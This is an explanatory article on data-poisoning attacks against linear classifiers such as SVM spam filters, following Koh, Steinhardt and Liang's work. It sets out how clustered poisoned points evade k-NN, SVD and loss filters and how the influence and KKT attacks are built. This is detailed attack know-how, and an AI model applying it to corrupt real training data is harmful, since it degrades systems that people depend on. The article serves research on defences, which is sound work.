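# Data poisoning attacks that evade outlier detection

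## Poisoned training data and the filters that look for outliers

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. Attackers can do this because companies and researchers train machine learning models on material from outside sources, such as web pages, product reviews and user reports, and seldom know who wrote each item or why.

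A mail provider might train a spam classifier on messages that its users have marked as spam or legitimate, and retrain it every week on all of them. The classifier counts words and learns a weight for each, so that "prize" counts towards spam and "agenda" counts against it. An attacker opens a few hundred accounts and submits messages full of "agenda", "invoice" and "attached", all marked as spam. After the next retraining, those words count towards spam too, and customers' legitimate mail ends up in the junk folder. The attacker did this without breaking into anything. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that getting access to the data can be as easy as opening a user account.

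*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists some real incidents. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements from the users it was meant to learn from, and a group of extremists submitted mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search. The survey sorts poisoning by the attacker's aim. An indiscriminate attack raises the overall error on ordinary test data, as in the mail example, and amounts to a denial of service. A targeted attack causes errors only on chosen test inputs. For example, a spammer may only want one campaign to reach people's inboxes. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a trigger pattern, such as an odd string of characters in the subject line, but to behave normally without it.

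Indiscriminate attacks are the hardest to carry out, because they have to change the model's answers on much of the data. Koh and colleagues ask how an attacker who controls only 1% of the training data could cause a 10% increase in test error.

### The game between attacker and defender

Koh and colleagues treat poisoning as a zero-sum game that starts from a clean training set C of n labelled points. Each point is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers (word counts, for example) and y is the label, +1 or −1. The attacker adds a set P of εn points, where the poison fraction ε is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. With 4,137 clean emails and ε = 3%, the attacker may add 124 emails. The attacker freely chooses the labels and contents of the added points, provided each point is a valid input.

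The attacker in this game knows the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Few real attackers would know all that. The assumption follows a rule of security engineering that a defence should hold even against a well-informed opponent, and Cinà and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating defences against a fully informed attacker as a worst case. Knowing the test data in advance can be realistic. For example, someone who wants a fake-news classifier to pass every article from one website has chosen the test inputs themselves, and the defender cannot know which ones they are.

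The defender receives the n + εn points mixed together and does not know which are poisoned. They delete the points that look abnormal and train a linear classifier on the rest.

A linear classifier holds one weight per feature, collected in a vector θ. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier whose training rests on the hinge loss:

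ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y θᵀx)

The quantity y θᵀx is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. A point with a margin of 1 or more costs nothing. A margin of 0.4 costs 0.6, although the prediction is correct, and a margin of −5 costs 6. The defender picks the θ that minimises the average hinge loss over the training set D plus a penalty on large weights:

L(θ; D) = (λ/2) ‖θ‖² + average of ℓ(θ; x, y) over D

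The penalty is the regularisation term, and λ sets its strength.

Much of the attacker's power comes from the hinge loss having no upper bound. If the defender could instead minimise the share of misclassified points, an attacker who controlled a fraction ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the training error, or about three percentage points when ε is 3%. But minimising misclassifications directly is computationally hard, so practitioners use a convex substitute such as the hinge loss, under which a poisoned point can add far more to the training objective than one mistake would. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks of Koh and colleagues raised the error of an SVM spam classifier from 3% to 24%.

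Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning more harmful, even though it limits the effect of any single point. A strongly regularised model has trouble fitting both the poisoned and the clean points, and if it fits the clean points poorly, the test error rises.

### Five filters

A filter is a rule that scores each training point for abnormality and deletes the highest-scoring points before training. The papers call this data sanitisation. All the filters that Koh and colleagues study share one procedure. The defender first computes some summary β of the training data, then uses β to give every point a score s(x, y), and sets a threshold τ(y) for each class so that a fixed share of the class lies above it. What remains open to the attacker is the feasible set, all the points that the filter would let through and that are valid inputs:

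F(β) = {(x, y) : (x, y) is a valid input and s(x, y) < τ(y)}

Validity matters for text because a message cannot contain 2.7 copies of a word or a negative number of them. The five filters differ in how they summarize the data and how they score each point.

- The L2 filter computes the centre μ(y) of each class, the average of its points, and scores a point by its distance from the centre of its own class: s(x, y) = ‖x − μ(y)‖. The intuition is that genuine members of a class resemble its average member.
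- The slab filter uses the same centres but counts only displacement along the line that joins them: s(x, y) = |(μ(+1) − μ(−1))ᵀ(x − μ(y))|. This is the direction in which the two classes differ, so a shift along it matters most to the classifier.
- The loss filter first trains a model θ₀ on all the data, with nothing deleted, and scores each point by its loss under that model: s(x, y) = ℓ(θ₀; x, y). If a model fits a point badly even after training on it, the label or the content is suspect.
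- The SVD filter takes its name from singular value decomposition, a way of finding the few directions that account for most of a data set. With those directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is the part of x that they leave unexplained: s(x, y) = ‖(I − VVᵀ)x‖. Clean data should lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and poison may stick out of it. Koh and colleagues keep just enough directions to leave an approximation error of 5%.
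- The k-NN filter scores a point by the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set, with k = 5. A genuine point should have others like it nearby.

The slab filter makes up for a weakness of the L2 filter in high dimensions. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) had used it before. If emails are described by 5,116 word features, and each feature of an ordinary message differs from the class average by 0.1, the message lies 0.1 × √5116, or about 7, from the centre. The L2 threshold must be at least 7 to keep such messages. An attacker can then match 5,115 features to the average and use the full distance of 7 on the one feature that does the most harm. The slab filter limits how far a point can lie from its class centre in one direction, along the line between the two centres. For a linear model, the loss filter does something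 similar, but in a direction determined by training.

In this game, the defender fits every filter on data that already contain the poison. The attacker therefore has some influence over the class centres, the preliminary model θ₀ and the leading directions, and the k-NN filter can count poisoned points as neighbours. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that this can matter a lot when the fraction of poison is large. They compared a filter fitted on the poisoned data with an "oracle" filter fitted independently of the poison. On a digit-recognition task with 30% poison, their attack raised the test error to 40% against the first filter, while their approximate upper bound on the test error from any attack against the oracle was 7%. The effect is milder with 3% poison or less. So few points, each within a bounded distance, move a class centre very little, so the L2 and slab filters stay nearly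 where the clean data would have put them.

A defender who owns some trusted data can avoid the problem. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) proposed a filter that uses such data in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the defender splits a trusted data set by class, fits one distance-based detector per class, and removes any new sample whose score exceeds a threshold. Koh and colleagues leave trusted data out of their game because it is expensive and sometimes impossible to collect. A defender with plenty of it could also train on it alone. Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small trusted set is enough to filter the data without discarding clean points that are unlike it.

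All five filters are automatic, so a poisoned email that evades them could still be obvious to a person. It may be a bag of word counts that no grammatical sentence could produce, which anyone who read it would notice at once. Koh and colleagues assume there is far too much data for anybody to read.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

With these pieces in place, the attacker's task is a single optimisation problem. Write B for the procedure that fits the filter. The attacker chooses P so as to

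maximise the test error of θ̂,

where |P| = ε|C|,

β = B(C ∪ P),

θ̂ = the θ that minimises L(θ; (C ∪ P) ∩ F(β)).

The last two lines describe the defender's response, which is to fit the filter on all the data, delete whatever falls outside F(β), and train on the rest. The attacker's choice of poison is therefore a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that it contains another optimisation problem, the defender's training.

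The inner problem is easy because the regularised hinge loss is convex and has a single best θ. The outer problem is generally not convex, and solving it exactly is intractable. The poisoned points affect the test error only through θ̂, which depends on them in a complicated way. To learn how changing one word count in one poisoned email affects the test error, the attacker would in principle have to refit the filter, check which points survive, retrain the SVM and count its mistakes. With 124 poisoned emails of 5,116 features each, the attacker has more than 630,000 word counts to choose. The test error also changes in jumps, since most small changes to a poisoned point leave every prediction the same and so give the attacker no gradient to use.

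Koh and colleagues simplify the problem in two ways. They replace the test error with the average hinge loss on the test data, which varies smoothly enough to optimise. They also assume that the filter deletes no clean points, so that if every poisoned point lies in the feasible set, the defender trains on all of C ∪ P. The second assumption favours the defender, since an attacker might otherwise place poison so that the filter deletes especially useful clean points. The simplified problem is to maximise L(θ̂; test data) over sets P that lie inside F(β). It is still bilevel, and even methods that seek only a local optimum are slow on it. The paper's three attacks, called influence, KKT and min-max, approximate a solution in different ways.

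### Four data sets and a scoring rule

The experiments use the same four two-class tasks that Steinhardt and colleagues had used a year earlier. Enron contains spam and legitimate emails, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. Both represent each text by its word counts. MNIST-1-7 contains images of handwritten ones and sevens, represented by pixel values between 0 and 1. Dogfish contains images of dogs and fish, represented by a neural network's internal representations of them. Koh and colleagues let these features take any real value.

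| Data set | Training points | Test points | Features | Test error of an SVM trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 4,137 | 1,035 | 5,116 | 2.9% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 2,163 | 784 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 600 | 2,048 | 1.3% |

The same attack can do severe damage on one data set and very little on another. MNIST-1-7 has many more points than features, and a flat boundary separates its classes almost perfectly. IMDB has more than three times as many features as points, and its classes overlap enough that an SVM misclassifies nearly one review in eight even without an attack. Koh and colleagues suspect that high dimension and poor separation make a data set vulnerable, but they call the question open.

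In every test, the defender deletes the 5% of each class with the highest outlier scores, and the attacker adds at most 3%, so the filter deletes more points than the attacker adds. For Enron at the full 3% dose, the training set holds 4,261 points, including 124 poisoned ones, and the filter deletes about 213. If the poisoned points had the highest scores and were divided fairly evenly between the classes, the filter would remove them all. An attack at this dose therefore succeeds only if the poisoned points score lower than many genuine ones.

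Koh and colleagues score an attack by its worst result. They build one set of poisoned points, run each of the five filters against it separately, and record the smallest increase in test error. If an attack pushed the error to 25% under four filters and to 5% under the fifth, its score would be 5%. This rule represents an attacker who does not know which filter the defender has chosen and has to be ready for any of them. An attack that defeats only the filter it was built for therefore scores poorly. The rule does not cover a defender who runs all five filters one after another.

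### Why filtering looked like enough

Filtering seems to present the attacker with a dilemma. Poisoned points that resemble clean data should have little effect on the model, because they add little information to the clean data. To do damage, the attacker must therefore use unusual points, which a filter deletes. The defender does not need to know anything about the attack in advance. With no limit on distance, an attacker can change the model almost at will by placing a few points far enough away. The L2 filter alone prevents this crudest form of attack.

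Most evidence up to 2018 suggested that outlier filters could catch poisoned data. Paudice and colleagues examined the so-called optimal attacks on linear classifiers, which degrade a model severely with a small fraction of poison. They found that the poisoned points were quite different from genuine ones, so filtering the data beforehand could detect them. Researchers had designed these attacks with limits on the number of points, or with a requirement that inputs be valid, such as whole-number word counts, but with no penalty for being unlike genuine data. Without that penalty, an optimiser tends to push the points outward, where the loss is large but a distance filter can also find them. Koh and colleagues report that none of the existing attacks they tested got past their filters.

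In one comparison, the attacker took real examples from the test set, flipped their labels and added them to the training set. This attack is fast to compute and its points have entirely realistic features, but it did far less damage than attacks that also design the features. Once a filter is in place, an attacker seems to need control over the features to do a lot of damage with a few points.

All this evidence concerns attackers who did not take the filter into account. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat, and *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* warns that such attacks can bypass some outlier filters. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) observes that earlier work on defences had concentrated on removing outliers. It calls this approach brittle because the detectors depend on the training data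 or the model, and the attacker can influence both. Koh and colleagues concluded that designers should test any defence against attacks built to evade it, and suggested Sever, a then-new robust training method, as a candidate.

The dilemma also has a gap, because a poisoner places all 124 emails at once and can choose each one with the other 123 in mind. The dilemma treats each poisoned point separately, as if it had to look normal by comparison with the clean data alone. That fairly describes the anomalies statisticians developed these detectors for, such as faulty sensor readings or typing errors, which arise independently of one another.

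## The influence attack: clustered points moved by gradient ascent

An attacker who places all 124 poisoned emails at once can use some of them to make the others look normal. The three attacks of Koh and colleagues do this by putting the poisoned points in a few tight clusters, which gets them past the k-NN, SVD and loss filters. Clustering does not help against the L2 and slab filters, so the attacks also require every poisoned point to pass those two. The influence attack combines clustering with these constraints most directly. It moves the poisoned points step by step in the direction that raises the test loss, and pulls them back whenever they would fail the L2 or slab filter.

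### Why a cluster looks normal

The k-NN filter is the easiest to evade. Suppose genuine emails usually have their fifth-nearest neighbour within 6 units, and the attacker wants to place a poisoned email 20 units from any genuine one. A single email there has a score of at least 20, so the filter deletes it. But if the attacker submits six identical emails, each has five others at distance zero, so its score is zero, the lowest possible, no matter how far it is from the genuine emails.

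The SVD filter keeps the directions in which the data have the most squared length and scores each point by how much of it lies outside those directions. Suppose 62 poisoned emails each stick out by a length r from the subspace of the clean data. If they stick out in 62 different directions, each direction gains only r², which is probably too little for the filter to keep it, and all 62 emails get high scores. If they stick out in the same direction, that direction gains 62r² and the filter is much more likely to keep it, in which case the emails get very low scores.

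The loss filter removes points that have a high loss under a preliminary model θ₀, which is trained on data that includes the poison. In a training set of 4,261 emails, a single odd email carries about 0.02% of the weight in the average loss, so training can leave it with a high loss. A cluster of 62 identical emails carries about 1.5%. Fitting one of them fits them all, which lowers the average loss far more than fitting a single odd email would, so the whole cluster ends up with a lower loss. However, the attacker cannot be sure that the loss will be low enough to pass the filter. Koh and colleagues found that clustering usually works against this filter but concede that it relies partly on luck.

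A handful of points can change what these filters count as normal, which Koh and colleagues compare to overfitting. The L2 and slab filters are much less sensitive because they depend on the data only through the two class centres. If an attacker adds 62 poisoned emails to a class of 2,000 clean ones, all at the same spot 7 units from the centre, the centre moves by 7 × 62/2,062, or about 0.2 units. The poisoned emails are still about 6.8 units away from it, so stacking them gains the attacker very little.

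### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that, against two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker who stacks the poisoned emails does not need many more of them to do as much harm as 124 emails spread across the feasible set.

Their theorem concerns a defender who discards every point outside a fixed feasible set and then minimises the regularised average loss. For each label, the set of feasible inputs must be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. If some set of ñ poisoned points inside the feasible set makes the defender learn the parameters θ̂, then so does a set of at most ñ points that contains only two distinct points, one from each class. The number of copies of each may have to be fractional.

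The reason is easiest to see for the hinge loss. A training point affects the SVM only through its push on the weights. If its margin is below 1, the gradient of its loss is −yx, so it pushes the weights in the direction yx. If its margin is above 1, it doesn't push. If its margin is exactly 1, where the hinge loss has a kink, it can push with any strength α between 0 and 1. The training objective is at its minimum when these pushes balance the regularisation term's pull towards zero.

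Now take m poisoned points with the label +1, at positions x₁, …, xₘ, pushing with strengths α₁, …, αₘ. Let A be the sum of the strengths, and let x̄ be the average of the positions weighted by strength:

x̄ = (α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ) / A

Together the points exert a total push of A·x̄. Since x̄ is a weighted average of feasible points and the feasible set is convex, x̄ is feasible. Its margin is the same weighted average of their margins, none of which is above 1, so a point at x̄ can also push. The attacker can therefore replace the m points with A copies of x̄, which exert the same total push. The same replacement works for the points labelled −1. The pushes still cancel at θ̂, and because the regularised loss has only one minimum, training still arrives at θ̂. A is at most m but need not be a whole number, which is why there can be fractional copies.

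Logistic regression is less simple because the strength of each push varies smoothly with the margin, so a point at the average position may push more weakly than the points it replaces. Koh and colleagues cover every loss of the form c(−yθᵀx), where c is convex, increasing and twice differentiable, and the ratio c″/c′ never rises. These conditions, which logistic regression meets, ensure that the attacker never needs more copies than there were original points. The general proof uses the Carathéodory number of a set, which is the number of its members needed to write any point in its convex hull as a weighted average. The attacker needs more clusters when there are more classes. An SVM with k classes requires k(k − 1) clusters, which gives 2 for two classes and 90 for the ten handwritten digits.

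The theorem's conditions hold only approximately in practice. The L2, slab, SVD and loss filters all have convex feasible sets. The k-NN filter does not, but stacked points evade it anyway. The feasible set is not fixed, because the defender fits the filter on data that include the poison, so collapsing a scattered attack into two clusters changes the filter. Koh and colleagues argue that this change tends to favour the attacker, for the reasons given above, so if the scattered points were feasible, the clustered ones probably are too. Word counts also violate convexity, because the average of two emails' counts may not be a whole number.

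Koh and colleagues note that the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy, so that a defender can't easily find and delete the poisoned points as exact duplicates. If the copies then lie half a unit apart, the k-NN filter gives them a score of about 0.5, still far below a genuine email's score of 6. The defender could delete near-duplicates as well, but would have to decide how similar two emails must be to count as duplicates, and genuine mail contains many newsletters and form replies that differ in only a few words.

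### The L2 and slab filters as constraints

Clustering does not evade two of the filters, but the attacker can work out their rules in advance and keep the poisoned points within them. These rules depend slightly on the poison, so Koh and colleagues remove this dependence by fitting the class centres and thresholds on the clean data alone, which the attacker knows. Every poisoned point must then lie in F(β) with β = B(C) instead of B(C ∪ P), and the rest of the attacker's problem is unchanged.

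The L2 filter confines each poisoned point to a ball around its class centre, and the slab filter confines it to the space between two parallel planes. Each point must lie in both regions, because the attack has to work whichever filter the defender has chosen. It must also be a valid input.

The approximation is good when the poison is a small share of the data, since the centres hardly move. An attacker who wants to do better can optimise the poisoned points against the current filter, refit the filter on the clean and poisoned data together, and repeat. Each round makes progress as long as the points are still feasible after the refit. This lets the attacker benefit from their own influence over the filter, particularly the slab filter, because poisoned points can shift the two class centres and so slightly turn the line between them. The slab filter may then count only part of a displacement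 that it would previously have counted in full.

### Rounding the word counts

For images, and for the neural-network features of the Dogfish data, the attacker can now move the points freely. Emails are harder because word counts must be whole numbers, so they can't be changed in small steps. Steinhardt and colleagues had dealt with this in 2017 by randomised rounding. The attacker first solves the problem as if fractions were allowed, then rounds each count up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve its average. A count of 2.7 becomes 3 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. This suits an SVM because the poisoned points' combined effect on training depends on the sum of their positions, which stays about the same after rounding.

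Rounding does not preserve a point's distance from the class centre. Suppose the attacker's ideal email contains half a copy each of 400 words that rarely occur in genuine emails of its class, so the class average for each word is close to zero. The email's squared distance from the centre is 400 × 0.25 = 100, so its distance is 10. After rounding, about 200 of the words appear once and the rest don't appear, which raises the squared distance to about 200 and the distance to about 14. If the threshold is 10, the L2 filter removes the rounded email, although the fractional version would have passed.

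This happens with every fractional count, because random variation adds to the expected squared distance and never reduces it. Steinhardt and colleagues had allowed for it by using a stricter threshold during the optimisation, to leave a safety margin. But a stricter threshold also rules out points that would have survived rounding, and so makes the attack weaker. Koh and colleagues instead put the effect of rounding into the constraint. If x̂ is the rounded version of x, and μ is the class centre, they require that

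E‖x̂ − μ‖² = E‖x̂‖² − 2xᵀμ + ‖μ‖² ≤ τ²,

where E stands for the average over the random rounding. The only part that differs from the ordinary L2 constraint is E‖x̂‖², and it can be computed exactly, word by word. A word with the fractional count x contributes

f(x) = x(⌈x⌉ + ⌊x⌋) − ⌈x⌉⌊x⌋,

where ⌈x⌉ and ⌊x⌋ are x rounded up and down. For a count of 2.7 this gives 2.7 × 5 − 6 = 7.5, slightly more than 2.7² = 7.29.

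The function f equals x² at every whole number and is a straight line between consecutive whole numbers. It is therefore the maximum of the linear functions (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1) for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each word i, the attacker adds a variable tᵢ, requires it to be at least as large as each of these functions of xᵢ, and replaces E‖x̂‖² with the sum of the tᵢ. Every condition is then linear, so a standard solver can easily handle the constraint. For each word, k can stop at the word's highest count in the data set.

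The repair also changes which emails the optimiser favours. Under the ordinary L2 constraint, half a copy of a word adds 0.25 to the squared distance and a whole copy adds 1, so spreading the poison thinly over many words helps the attack until rounding removes the advantage. Under the repaired constraint, half a copy adds 0.5, so fractional counts no longer have this advantage. Koh and colleagues found that few counts in the resulting solutions needed rounding.

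That also helps with clustering. Rounding each copy of a point separately moves the copies apart. Two independent roundings of the email with 400 half-counts would differ in about 200 words and lie about 14 units apart, too far to form a cluster. With only 10 half-counts, they would differ in about five words and lie about 2 units apart. Koh and colleagues also compute only a half or a third as many rounded points and add each one two or three times. For Enron, that means 62 rounded emails used twice or about 41 used three times.

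The repaired constraint controls the squared distance only on average, so individual emails can still land outside the L2 threshold by chance. They can also end up with a higher loss than planned and be removed by the loss filter.

### From a change in one email to a change in test loss

The attack depends on calculating how the test loss would change if the attacker moved a poisoned point slightly. Testing this by trial would take thousands of training runs for a single step. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate all these effects at once from the current model. The attack is named after these functions, which Koh and Liang had applied to machine learning models in 2017.

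Let x̃ be the position of a poisoned point, m the number of copies of it, and N the total number of training points. The gradient of the test loss with respect to x̃ is

∂L/∂x̃ = −(m/N) · gᵀ H⁻¹ M

The vector g is the gradient of the average test loss with respect to the weights θ. Its entry for each word gives the change in test loss per unit increase in that word's weight. Computing g takes one pass over the test data.

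M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃, which describes how the poisoned point's push on the weights changes as the point moves. For a point with a margin below 1, the push is yx̃, so M is −y times the identity matrix. Adding one more copy of "agenda" to an email labelled as spam increases the email's push on the weight of "agenda" by one unit and doesn't directly affect any other weight.

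H is the Hessian of the training objective, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to θ. It measures how strongly the rest of the training set holds the weights in place. Before the move, all the pushes on the weights cancel. The move upsets this balance, and the weights shift until the pushes cancel again. A small shift is enough in directions where the objective curves steeply, but the weights have to move further where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the change in push into the resulting change in the weights. The factor m/N accounts for the copies' share of the training set. Koh and colleagues omit it, which changes the length of the step for a given point but not its direction.

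For a point with a margin below 1, the three parts combine into (m/N)·y·H⁻¹g. If H were the same in all directions, the attacker would move the positive points along g and the negative points the opposite way. In the spam example, with spam as the positive class, more weight on "prize" helps the classifier recognise spam and so lowers the test loss, which makes the entry of g for "prize" negative. More weight on "agenda" raises the loss, so its entry is positive. An attacker following the gradient therefore takes "prize" out of the poisoned emails labelled as spam and puts "agenda" in, as the attacker in the introductory example did by intuition. Multiplying by H⁻¹ favours changes that the clean emails do little to counteract.

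The ordinary hinge loss causes a difficulty here. It consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Taken literally, the Hessian contains nothing but the regularisation term, H = λI, as if the training points offered no resistance at all. In fact the points that sit exactly at a margin of 1 do much to hold an SVM's boundary in place. Koh and colleagues therefore use a smoothed hinge loss to calculate the gradient. The usual choice, for a margin z, is

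t · log(1 + exp((1 − z)/t)),

which approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. For a small positive t it rounds off the kink, and points with margins close to 1 then contribute curvature to H. M also acquires a second term for poisoned points in this range, because moving such a point changes its margin and so how hard it pushes.

With the gradient in hand, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker fixes how many poisoned points will have each label. Labels cannot change in small steps, so the attacker runs the attack for several different splits and keeps the best.
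2. They train the SVM on the clean data together with the current poison, and compute the gradient for the positive point and for the negative point.
3. They move each point a short way along its gradient.
4. If a point has left the feasible set, they replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. They go back to step 2 and continue until the test loss stops rising. For text, they finish by rounding the word counts.

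The projection keeps the optimiser from pushing the points further and further out, as it did in the earlier attacks that filters caught easily. If the L2 filter were the only constraint, projection would move a point straight back towards its class centre until it reached the surface of the ball. There is no such simple rule once the slab filter and the limits on valid inputs are included. But all these regions are convex, so there is always exactly one nearest point, and a general-purpose solver can find it efficiently.

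Gradient attacks on SVMs were already several years old when Koh and colleagues began with a basic version, in which the attacker moves each of the 124 poisoned emails separately. The emails start in different places and usually end up far apart, where filters can find them. By the two-point theorem, the attacker can in principle do just as well by optimising only one positive and one negative point and copying them. This cuts the gradients and projections per step from 124 to 2, and the copies are clustered from the start.

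### What the attack achieved

With 3% poison, the influence attack raised the test error on Enron from about 3% to 18.3%, or from about 30 to about 190 of the 1,035 test emails.

The 18.3% figure is for an attacker who fits the filter once, on the clean data. Koh and colleagues found that refitting the filter between steps adds only a few percentage points at this amount of poisoning. Refitting mainly helps against the slab filter, which had lowered the error on Enron by only a few points, so the attacker had little to regain.

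Refitting matters far more when there is a lot of poison. Koh and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, ten times their usual limit. About 3,900 poisoned images raised the test error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 points with it. This fits Steinhardt and colleagues' earlier finding that 30% poison can turn the line between the class centres far enough to disable the slab filter.

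With 3% poison or less, the attacks did much less damage on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish than on Enron. Steinhardt and colleagues had already computed upper bounds suggesting that the L2 and slab filters protect these two data sets fairly well, and the stronger attacks did not contradict that. So the Enron result does not mean that 3% poison will lower the accuracy of every linear classifier trained on filtered data by 15 points.

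Koh and colleagues also removed components of the attack on Enron to see which ones mattered. Replacing the linear-programming repair with plain randomised rounding lowered the test error by a few percentage points. When they also dropped clustering and optimised every poisoned email separately, the attack became much weaker. Its points still satisfied the L2 and slab constraints, because the attack was designed to satisfy them. But the loss and SVD filters now removed many of the scattered emails, and the test error against those two filters never exceeded 11%.

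An error of 11% is still almost four times the clean rate, so an attack designed to evade only the L2 and slab filters also partly evades the others. The rest of the damage came largely from clustering the poisoned points, which takes the attacker almost no extra effort. In the ablation, the loss and SVD filters caught a good part of the attack when the points were not clustered, and stopped working well only when they were.

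Much of the attack's success on Enron came from knowing the test emails. When Koh and colleagues had the attacker maximise the loss on the clean training data instead, the poison raised the test error to only 10.9%. They suspect that the attack overfits to the test set, since every step moves the points in the direction that most increases the loss on those emails. For an attacker who wants to degrade a spam filter in general, 10.9% is probably the more realistic figure, though an attacker with a separate sample of similar mail to optimise against would likely do somewhat better.

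The attack is also slow. On two processor cores and a graphics card, it took 286 minutes to reach a test error of 17% on Enron. Most of that time was spent computing the product H⁻¹g, which the attacker has to recompute at every step because the model has changed. For Enron, H has 5,116 rows and columns, or about 26 million entries. For IMDB it would have about 8 billion, and Koh and colleagues did not run the attack there because the data set was too large.

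More computing time would not necessarily make the attack stronger, either. The gradient describes only the effect of a small move from the current position, and the attacker follows it until no small move increases the damage. The influence attack sometimes gets stuck there, even if there is a much more damaging arrangement of the two points elsewhere in the feasible set, because the arrangements in between are less damaging.

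## The KKT attack and its successors: steering training towards a chosen model

The influence attack can get stuck because the attacker improves the poisoned points in small steps without aiming for a particular model. In the KKT attack, the second of the three by Koh and colleagues, the attacker first picks the weights they want the defender to learn, called the decoy parameters, and then looks for poisoned points that make training produce those weights. Good decoy parameters have a high test error, but a small amount of poison is enough to make them the best fit to the training data.

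Choosing the target model first removes most of the difficulty, because the attacker no longer has to work out how training responds to every change in the poison. They only need to find poison points that make training produce that model. For a convex training objective, those points have to satisfy a single equation.

### Making a chosen model the best fit

The equation is easiest to see in a simpler case than spam filtering. Suppose the defender has 100 numbers with an average of 0, and "training" means finding the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². That θ is the mean of the numbers. The attacker can add three numbers and wants training to return 0.3.

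The gradient of one number's loss is θ − x. At θ = 0.3, the gradients of the 100 clean numbers add up to 100 × 0.3 = 30. Training stops at 0.3 only if all the gradients add up to zero, so the three added numbers must contribute −30, or −10 each. Solving 0.3 − z = −10 gives z = 10.3. The new mean is then 30.9/103 = 0.3.

Now suppose a filter deletes every number above 4. The attacker can no longer reach 0.3, but they can bring the sum of the gradients closest to zero by putting all three numbers at 4. Each then contributes −3.7, which leaves a total of 18.9, and training ends at 12/103, or about 0.117.

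The KKT attack does the same with thousands of weights. Write φ for the decoy parameters and g for the average gradient of the clean points' loss at φ. Training arrives at φ if

g + λφ + (1/n) · (sum of ∇ℓ(φ; x, y) over the poisoned points) = 0.

The attacker knows the clean data and has fixed φ, so g and λφ are constants that need computing only once, and the poisoned points have to cancel them. Strictly, λφ should be multiplied by 1 + ε, because the training loss averages over n + εn points, but Koh and colleagues omit this factor, which makes little difference when ε is 3%. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the general conditions for a minimum in constrained optimisation, which here simply require the gradient to be zero.

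### The problem for a support vector machine

By the two-point theorem, the attacker can put all the poison in one positive point x₊ and one negative point x₋. Let ε₊ and ε₋ be their shares, which add up to ε. The two points' hinge-loss gradients are −x₊ and +x₋, so the attacker has to

minimise ‖g + λφ − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋‖²,

where φᵀx₊ ≤ 1,

−φᵀx₋ ≤ 1,

and both points lie in the feasible set.

If some pair of points makes φ optimal, the minimum is zero. Otherwise the solution is the pair that comes closest to cancelling the gradient, like the three numbers at 4. The two inequalities keep both margins at or below 1, so that both points contribute to the gradient. The preprint also prints x₊ in the second inequality, which must be a misprint because it would leave the negative point's margin without a limit.

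With the shares fixed, the expression inside the norm is linear in the two points, so the squared norm is convex. The feasible set is also convex, so a standard solver can find the globally optimal pair. If the shares could also vary, the products ε₊x₊ and ε₋x₋ would make the problem non-convex. Koh and colleagues therefore try seven splits, from all the poison in the positive class to all of it in the negative class, and solve a separate problem for each.

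The split between labels matters because word counts can't be negative. Suppose the entry of g + λφ for "agenda" is 0.06 and the entry for "prize" is −0.03. If training started from the decoy, the clean emails and the regularisation term would then lower the weight for "agenda" and raise the weight for "prize". If half of the 3% poison carries each label, each email labelled as spam needs four more copies of "agenda" than each one labelled as legitimate (0.015 × 4 = 0.06), and two fewer copies of "prize". If all the poison is labelled as spam, each email needs two copies of "agenda" and minus one copy of "prize", which is impossible.

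### Finding decoy parameters

The attacker probably can't get the defender to learn decoy weights that have a high loss on the clean data. The clean data make up 97% of the training set, so other weights would fit the whole set better and the defender would learn those instead. The attacker needs weights that do badly on the test data but still fit the clean training data reasonably well.

Koh and colleagues find candidates for φ by flipping the labels of examples from the test set, adding r copies of each to the clean training data and training an SVM on the result. The flipped examples are used only to produce φ and never enter the defender's training set. The resulting weights tend to do badly on the test set because the SVM was trained partly on flipped labels from it.

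An informal argument suggests that the same weights don't fit the clean data too badly. Training chose φ because it has the lowest loss on the clean and flipped examples together, so on that mixture it does at least as well as the clean model θ_c. With F for the flipped examples, it follows that

L(φ; C) ≤ L(θ_c; C) + (|F|/|C|) · L(θ_c; F).

The bound is useful only if F is small and the clean model has a low loss on F. For example, if F is a tenth the size of C and the clean model's average loss on F is 0.5, the decoy's loss on the clean data is at most 0.05 higher than the lowest possible.

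Many of the decoys in the experiments went well beyond this. For Enron, Koh and colleagues used between 1 and 33 copies, and loss thresholds that kept from 45% to 95% of the 1,035 test emails. The flipped sets therefore ranged from about 11% of the size of the clean training set to nearly eight times its size. The paper also describes the choice of test emails in two conflicting ways. In the pseudocode, they are emails that the clean model fits badly under their true labels. In the account of the experiments, they are emails with a high loss under their flipped labels, which are mostly ones that the clean model classifies correctly. The informal argument supports only the first version.

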